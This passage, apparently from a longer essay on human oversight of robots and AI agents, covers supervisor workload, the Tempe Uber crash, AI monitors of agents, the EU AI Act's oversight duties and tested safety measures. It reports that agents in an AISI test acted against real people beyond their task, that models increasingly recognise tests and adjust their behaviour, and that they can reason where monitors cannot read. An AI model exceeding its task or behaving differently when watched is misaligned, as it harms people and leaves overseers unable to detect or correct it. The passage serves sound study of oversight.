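Here N is the number of robots, T is the average time a robot works before it needs help, R is the average length of a rescue, and ρ is the share of the time the supervisor is busy. Suppose T is 20 minutes, R is one minute, calls for help come at random, and rescues vary widely in length. With ten robots, the supervisor is busy 46% of the time and a robot waits about 40 seconds on average. With 18 robots, the supervisor is busy 78% of the time and the average wait is about two minutes. With 30, the supervisor is busy 99% of the time, the average wait is just over nine minutes, and about a third of the robots are out of action at any moment. Once the supervisor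 is nearly always busy, each extra robot adds about a minute to the average wait.

If the agents don't ask for help, the supervisor has to find the failures. The experiments on requesting an expert suggest that an agent won't ask when it is confidently wrong. A supervisor who looks at each of ten screens for two seconds sees each one once every 20 seconds. The pedestrian in Tempe was visible to the car's sensors for 5.6 seconds. A danger visible for that long would begin and end between two looks at its screen 62% of the time, even if the supervisor never got tired or distracted.

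How many agents one person should supervise depends on what happens while a failed agent waits for help. A warehouse robot that stops and blocks an aisle can wait nine minutes, but a vehicle in traffic can't wait that long. One supervisor per vehicle is barely enough in that case.

### Agents that act faster than people

Some failures happen too fast for a person to prevent harm. Volvo had equipped the Tempe car with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, it would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The operator took 1.7 seconds to brake after looking up, so a person who first saw the danger 1.4 seconds before impact would have hit the pedestrian before touching the pedal. Protection against such fast dangers has to be automatic, like the filters that protect a robot during training. People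 can still decide where and when the machine may run, and stop it after the first warning signs.

The same applies to software agents, which can take many actions in the time it takes to read one. Developers therefore use monitors, programs that check an agent's actions and can block them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. The person then supervises the monitor and sees mainly what it reports. If the monitor rarely misses anything, the person can become complacent, just as a driver can with a reliable car.

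AISI has itself had trouble with fast agents. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its riskiest tests of this kind. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI then tightened the agents' internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests before resuming most of them. If an organisation that specialises in oversight needed these changes, an ordinary company shouldn't assume its staff will notice such behaviour in time.

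### Agents whose work the supervisor cannot judge

More time doesn't help a supervisor who can't tell good work from bad. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had up to ten minutes to check each program, yet they approved more of the incorrect ones after the model was trained than before. The problem grows as developers use reinforcement learning to train language models for long tasks, because the supervisor may know less about the task than the agent does.

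Many of these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that having supervisors read this text for signs of intended misbehaviour was a promising addition to other safety methods. They also warned that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and might not remain possible.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, after interviewing 25 experts and reviewing the literature, AISI concluded in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that existing methods largely worked for the models of the time. But it identified more than twenty ways in which those methods could get worse, and found that newer methods weren't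 ready to replace them. One early sign was that models were increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's tests of advanced models before release. By December, the tests showed that many of the properties oversight relies on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to Ifeng's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had reached about six minutes.

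This result shows that a model can do more of its thinking where no supervisor can read it. It doesn't show that models use this ability to hide anything, and the minutes are estimates of difficulty for people. But it weakens supervisors' assumption that a model needs to write down its plan to do something complicated. Written reasoning that shows no bad intentions is therefore weaker evidence that the model has none than it was a year ago.

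The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about what to fall back on. Some questioned whether watching an agent's actions, and blocking or undoing the suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. If it isn't, developers need stronger evidence before release that the model itself is trustworthy, and the experts also disagreed about how much current tests prove about that. Losing written reasoning would matter less in robotics, because most of the robot policies in the earlier sections never produced any, so their supervisors have always had only the actions to go by. Those actions are visible, and most people can recognize a failure such as a dropped plug.

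### What European law asks of the supervisor

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for areas like education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* gives as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must enable the people in charge of oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

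- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum.

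None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed them. This amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a product. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards that explain how to comply.

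The main criticism of such rules is older than the Act. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed the evidence on how people work with algorithms and concluded that, according to the vast majority of it, people can't provide the protection these policies assume. He argues that the policies do harm because they create a false sense of security and let vendors and policymakers avoid responsibility for the algorithm's mistakes. Green wrote about government decisions, but the NTSB came to the same view about people supervising machines, writing that they are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

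The Tempe crash supports the criticism, because the operator formally had much of what Article 14 requires. She could stop the automated system at any moment by braking, steering or pushing down a red knob, and she had completed a three-week course that covered the system's limitations.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty on automation bias as only a duty to send a notice. But Article 14 of the Act requires oversight to be effective, so in their view a notice that changes nobody's behaviour doesn't satisfy it. Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

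Article 14 of the EU AI Act may not work well against automation bias. It places the duty on the provider, but the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload and working conditions. Proof is also difficult, because one wrong decision rarely shows that bias caused it. One proposal is for experts to examine the conditions of oversight, for instance by checking decision times for signs of inattention. Pushing people to distrust the system may also lead them to overrule it when it is right, which is how many human-AI teams end up doing worse than the AI alone.

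The reply is persuasive as a reading of the law, but it doesn't refute Green's factual claim. If hardly anyone can watch a reliable machine for hours and catch its one failure, training and warnings won't make the oversight effective. But the Act also allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system itself, and the most useful would be those that work even when the supervisor isn't paying attention.

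### Measures with evidence behind them

Uber made many changes before it returned to public roads in December 2018, and the NTSB's account shows which of them were supported by tests.

| Measure | On the night of the crash | After the changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 0.2 seconds before impact | Volvo's collision warning stays on | Simulation: a warning 2.5 seconds before impact |
| Automatic braking | Volvo's system off, Uber's own suppressed | Both active | Simulations and a track test |
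| Speed and scope | Up to 45 mph on city and rural roads | Up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop | Calculation |
| Attention check | Recordings that supervisors rarely viewed | Live camera with a chime, and a second operator | No test of the effect |
| Operator training | At least three weeks | A new course with 30 hours of instruction and evaluation | No test of the effect |

The evidence is strongest for automatic braking. In Volvo's own simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, it avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also recreated the crash on a closed course, using a standard car of the same model and a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In Uber's own simulation, its revised software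 started braking more than four seconds before the time of the actual impact and prevented the crash.

An alert alone might have come too late. Volvo's warning would have come 2.5 seconds before the impact, and the operator had taken three seconds to respond to an alert earlier that evening. Alerts are therefore most useful when they come early and the system acts automatically if nobody responds. The usual objection is false alarms. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for nonexistent dangers after it stopped suppressing emergency braking, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

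Lower speed helps supervisors whether or not they are paying attention. From the end of the curve in Tempe, a driver at 44 mph had 2.7 seconds before it was too late to stop. At 25 mph, the braking distance would have been 7 metres instead of 21, and the driver would have had six seconds. The equivalent for a robot arm is a limit on speed and force near people, and for a software agent it is a limit on what the agent can reach, such as AISI's tighter control of internet access.

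A safe stop takes planning, because the safe state differs from machine to machine. A delivery robot can usually stand still, but a drone can't switch off its motors in the air. The Tempe car had a sensible procedure for leaving its mapped area. It warned the operator beforehand, and if she didn't take over, it sounded another alert and slowed down gradually. Uber had no comparable procedure for an emergency.

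The case for attention checks is weaker but still good. Before the crash, Uber's supervisors looked at camera recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem, but they still caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones in under a year. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed recordings of the operator in Tempe. The new camera sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds, and it sends a report to a supervisor. It would very probably have reacted when the Tempe operator looked away for 26.5 seconds, more than 23 minutes before the crash. Asking operators about their attention is no substitute. The Tempe operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet logged no input from her at that time.

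A camera can track where someone is looking but not what they are thinking. The NTSB reports no measurement of whether the chime or the second operator improved detection, and says only that these changes begin to address the problem.

Practice needs more rethinking than the other measures. Uber's old course already included motorised pedestrian dummies, and its operators routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The NTSB ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge as a factor in the crash. The operator was looking at her phone, so more lessons in emergency braking wouldn't have helped.

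Practice might do more if supervisors encountered failures more often. A company could plant failures in a simulator, on a closed track or in an agent's recorded work, at times the supervisor can't predict, and count how many the supervisor catches. The evidence that this would help is indirect. People detect failures better when failures are more common, but it is unclear how long the benefit would last once they return to a machine that hardly ever fails. The count would still be useful because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a training certificate can't show whether oversight is effective. As with a robot's success rate, a perfect score from only a few trials is weak evidence.
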